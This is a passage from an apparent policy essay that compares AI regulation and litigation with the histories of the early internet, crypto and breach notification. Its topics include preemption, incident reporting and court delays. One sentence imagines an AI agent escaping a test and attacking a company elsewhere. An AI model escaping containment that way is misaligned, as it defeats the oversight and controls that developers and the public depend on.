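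Those forecasts are a poor guide to the cost of frontier rules. Privacy laws cover a huge number of businesses, many of them small, while most of SB 53's duties fall on a few very rich companies. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that put big American technology companies' AI spending at more than $700 billion in 2026. Writing a safety framework probably costs little by comparison. A court order that delayed a new model for months could cost far more, but neither OpenAI nor the states have published an estimate.

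Uncertainty about whether a law will be enforced can itself hurt companies that prepare to comply. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's original AI law on the day the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, and that the court blocked it three days later. Companies that had prepared early were left worse off than those that waited.

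A single federal standard would not remove every difference between jurisdictions, because Congress can't preempt Canadian law. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

### Where the historical comparisons hold

The early internet and cryptocurrency support the worry that untested legal theories can guide an industry for years. Many lawyers treated the Prodigy ruling as important even though no appeals court had reviewed it, much as they now cite Conway's order in the Character.AI case. The SEC's retreat from crypto also resembles the FTC's reversal on Rytr. In both crypto and AI, some state officials kept going when federal ones stepped back, an attitude Bonta expressed as "if they're not going to do it, we'll do it" (Cleary Gottlieb).

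Both histories also suggest that written rules are easier to copy than lawsuits. Other states adopted California's breach notification law, and Congress borrowed from New York's stablecoin guidance. SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports likewise reappear in the House bills. Reporting rules can also help private companies. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that early cyber insurance mostly covered data breaches because state notification laws had given insurers some data on them. Insurers had much less data on other attacks, which companies could keep secret. Mandatory reports of AI incidents could give insurers similar data before a court has decided who is liable.

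The comparison with Section 230 is weaker politically. Congress was able to reverse the Prodigy ruling within nine months because almost nobody defended it. The AI suits have support from attorneys general of both parties and from bereaved parents, so a bill to end them would meet much more resistance. The legal question is also different, because users wrote the messages on Prodigy's boards, while OpenAI's model writes its own answers.

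Cryptocurrency is easier for regulators to measure than AI. An accountant can count the dollars behind a stablecoin, but no comparable test shows that a developer can control its next model. Crypto exchanges could also leave New York and keep operating elsewhere. OpenAI could move its laboratory out of California, but an agent that escaped from a test in Texas could still attack a company in San Francisco. When an exchange failed, a court could at least try to recover customers' money, but it could not recover what would be lost in the worst accidents that AI developers themselves describe.

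The largest difference is that AI models change far faster than lawmakers acted in these cases. It took about fifteen years after California's breach notification law took effect for all fifty states to have one, and sixteen years after Bitcoin for Congress to pass the first comprehensive statute for any kind of crypto token. On a widely used test of fixing software problems, the best AI models went from 60% to nearly 100% of human performance in one year, according to the Stanford AI Index that Ramakrishnan quotes.

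Litigation over these models lags behind their development. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, the month the Raine family sued over it, and brought it back after users protested. More than a year later, the California court had not decided whether ChatGPT was a product. California sued over the Hugging Face attack less than four months after it became public, which is fast for a state, but the experimental models involved will probably be obsolete before a trial.

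A temporary injunction is the quickest way for a court to intervene, but Florida's request for one had apparently been pending for more than two months by early December.
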